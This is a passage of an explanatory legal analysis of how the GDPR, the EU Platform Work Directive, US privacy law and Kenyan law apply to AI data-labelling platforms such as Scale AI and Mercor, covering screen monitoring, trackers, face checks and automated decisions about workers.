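The GDPR offers companies several legal grounds for using personal data, and Scale's dispute with noyb turns largely on two of them.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Regulators scrutinize consent when a company makes it a condition of a contract but doesn't need the data for that contract. They also doubt that employees can usually refuse an employer freely. Outlier's workers are officially freelancers, but those who depend on monitored projects are in much the same position as employees.

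The GDPR allows a company to collect a worker's data without the worker's agreement on the basis of legitimate interests. The company must need the data for a lawful interest, and must show that the worker's own interests and rights don't outweigh that interest. The GDPR gives fraud prevention as an example. If the worker later objects, the company must stop processing the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

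Scale has stressed publicly that contributors must consent to its practices. But Popular AI reports that Scale, in its August 2026 screen-monitoring notice, relies on legitimate interests rather than consent as its legal basis under the GDPR, and treats the browser's screen-sharing prompt as technical permission only. These positions are compatible, because a worker can click "agree" even if her click isn't what makes the monitoring lawful. Her agreement is therefore a weak defence of the screen tool, and Scale has to show that it needs the images.

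Scale has a reasonable case for capturing images of workers' screens. The trade in European accounts that AlgorithmWatch documented is the kind of fraud that can justify collecting data under the GDPR, Scale deletes ordinary images after a week, and workers can decline and look for unmonitored projects. But an image of the whole screen can include a bank statement or a message from a friend. Scale does not need the images if a log of pasting and a device record would catch most of the same cheats, but no published test has shown whether they would.

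noyb's complaints are not mainly about the screen tool, however, but about the trackers, the face checks and the unanswered requests for data, each of which raises a different legal problem.

**Trackers.** A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a website to get consent before storing or reading information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service that person has asked for. A legitimate interest is not enough. Ranking chatbot answers doesn't seem to require a request to TikTok, so Scale's best defence is probably to produce records showing that workers consented. Datadog, which helps find technical faults, is easier to justify, but it may not count as "strictly necessary" either. In noyb's announcement, its lawyer argues that tracking people constantly while they work "goes against all reasonable expectations".

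**Face checks.** The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Scale AI's 2025 policy gives only legitimate interests as the ground for verifying identity, though it acknowledges that the face measurements may count as biometric data. Noyb's complaints against the company allege that the face checks broke EU rules on such data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026).

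Scale may have asked for explicit consent separately, on the screen where the worker takes her selfie. That consent would look much freer if she could choose the alternative to face measurement that the policy mentions. So this part of the dispute may depend on whether a worker who asked for the alternative got it and kept her work.

A company normally has one month to answer a request for data and can take two more if the request is complicated. If four people really received no reply, Scale has few legal arguments. It could dispute the facts or show that it could not confirm who was asking.

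On this reading, noyb's case is strongest on the advertising trackers and the unanswered requests, while its case on the face checks depends on evidence that is not public. No regulator had ruled by early November. Scale has no main base in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead under the GDPR, as Rijo explains. Regulators in four countries could therefore reach different conclusions about similar facts. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

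### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A platform may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract or the worker explicitly consents, but it must then let the worker explain her side, get a human review and contest the outcome.

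Closing someone's account would almost certainly be serious enough, and withholding a week's pay probably would be too. It is harder to say what counts as a human decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed some drivers by automated means, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. If Scale's software flags a screenshot and an employee clicks "suspend" without looking at it, a court could well decide the same way.

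The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, calculating a worker's quality score could be one if the score largely determines which projects she gets. The Commission's reform package would also have weakened Article 22, which restricts such decisions, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' negotiators removed that part too.

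### The Platform Work Directive

A worker who fears losing her account has good reason not to use rights she must assert alone. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, puts more of the burden on platforms and gives workers' representatives a role. Its rules on data cover freelancers as well as employees.

It should reach most labelling platforms that use European workers. The definition covers companies that organise paid work at a client's request, provide the service at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, and the company can be based anywhere if people do the work in the EU. Scale might argue that it sells data and does not organise work, but that argument would be difficult for a company that recruits people, assigns them tasks and pays them for each one.

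The directive bans several uses of automated systems, even if the worker agrees. The right-hand column applies these bans to labelling, which no court has yet done.

| Platforms may not use automated systems to | Possible effect on labelling |
|---|---|
| Process data on workers' emotional or psychological state | Automated mood checks on red-teamers, even well-meant ones |
| Process data about private conversations | Screen images that show a worker's messages |
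| Collect data while a person is not offering or doing platform work | A recorder or tracker that keeps running after the session |
| Infer traits such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation | Profiling workers from their labels on sensitive topics |
| Identify someone by searching a database of biometric data | Comparing a new selfie with every face on file |

Under the last ban, a platform can still compare a worker's selfie with her passport photograph if the GDPR allows it. But the ban probably prevents the platform from searching all its workers' faces for people who have opened several accounts, which would be one of the more useful ways to catch them.

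Platforms must also tell workers in writing what they monitor and how automated systems affect their work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If a platform suspends or closes a worker's account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons, and it must reply within two weeks if she asks for a review. Platforms must ask for workers' views when assessing the risks of their data processing, and provide a channel for workers to contact one another privately. That channel could matter a good deal to workers whose secrecy agreements forbid them to discuss tasks in outside groups.

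Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Directives bind states, so a worker whose country missed the deadline generally can't enforce this one against a private company, though the GDPR still applies.

### The United States

American workers have sued under privacy, consumer and employment laws. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* quotes a partner at Clarkson, a law firm that represents gig workers in suits against Scale AI and several similar platforms. Scale has been accused of "bait-and-switch" recruitment that attracted people with promises of high pay.

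The March 2026 breach at Mercor led to a case more directly about data. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a class action that Hausfeld and another law firm filed in a federal court in California on 21 April. The firms allege that Mercor gathered recorded interviews, facial data, background checks, bank details and screenshots in one place and failed to protect them. Attackers allegedly took roughly four terabytes, about three of which were videos and identity documents. The court has not established these claims, and the lawyers making them are also looking for more clients.

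The suit is mostly about whether Mercor kept the data safe, rather than whether it could collect them. But the lawyers also allege that Mercor used AI scoring to build employment profiles that people could not meaningfully see, correct or challenge. For this claim they invoke the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders and employers, and which gives people the right to dispute errors. If the court accepted that a platform's scores are such reports, American workers would gain something close to the European right of access. That would stretch the law considerably, since platforms largely score workers for their own use, although the complaint also mentions review tools for Mercor's clients.

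Illinois has the best-known American law on face scans, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company measures someone's face, it must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must destroy the measurements once it no longer needs them, and no later than three years after her last interaction with the company. It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from them. People can sue without proving financial loss, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

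Platforms seem to have written their policies with this law in mind. Scale promises not to "sell, lease, trade, or profit from" its verification data, which is nearly the statute's wording. Scale keeps face measurements for up to two years and Invisible for up to three, both within the law's three-year limit.

Repeated checks used to be a large financial risk for platforms, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that each scan could be a separate violation. If a platform carelessly broke the law by scanning a worker once a month for two years, she could have claimed $24,000. The state amended the law in 2024 so that she can recover only once, which reduces her claim to $1,000.

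The Illinois law differs from the GDPR most in how far it lets employers pressure workers to consent. An Illinois employer may make signing the release a condition of the job, while in Europe that condition would cast doubt on the consent. A worker in Illinois must be told about a face scan, but the law gives her little way to refuse it and keep the work.

### Kenya and the ILO

Kenya, where many data workers live, passed a data protection law in 2019 that closely resembles the GDPR. The law covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, and it treats biometric data as sensitive. As in Europe, whether consent is freely given depends partly on whether a company made a contract conditional on consent to the use of data it didn't need.

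In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, to delete the iris scans it had collected from Kenyans in exchange for digital tokens. The court found that the tokens had induced people to consent and that the company had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. A labelling platform is in a stronger position because it pays people for work and uses biometric scans to check who is doing it. A project that buys face videos or photographs of identity documents looks much more like Worldcoin, because it pays for the data itself.

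Kenyans can sometimes also use European law. The GDPR protects people anywhere if a company handles their data as part of an EU office's activities, and content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria have used it to seek contracts and secrecy agreements that their employers never gave them. This doesn't help Kenyans if only an American platform handles their data. Someone who works through a rented European account is even worse off, because her data is filed under another person's name and she would have to admit to breaking the rules to claim it.

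An international standard could eventually narrow these differences. In June 2025 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, decided to work towards a binding convention on platform work, with a final vote scheduled for June 2026. The drafts covered automated systems and workers' personal data. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and usually take effect a year after the second ratification. A convention adopted on schedule therefore could not bind any country before mid-2027.
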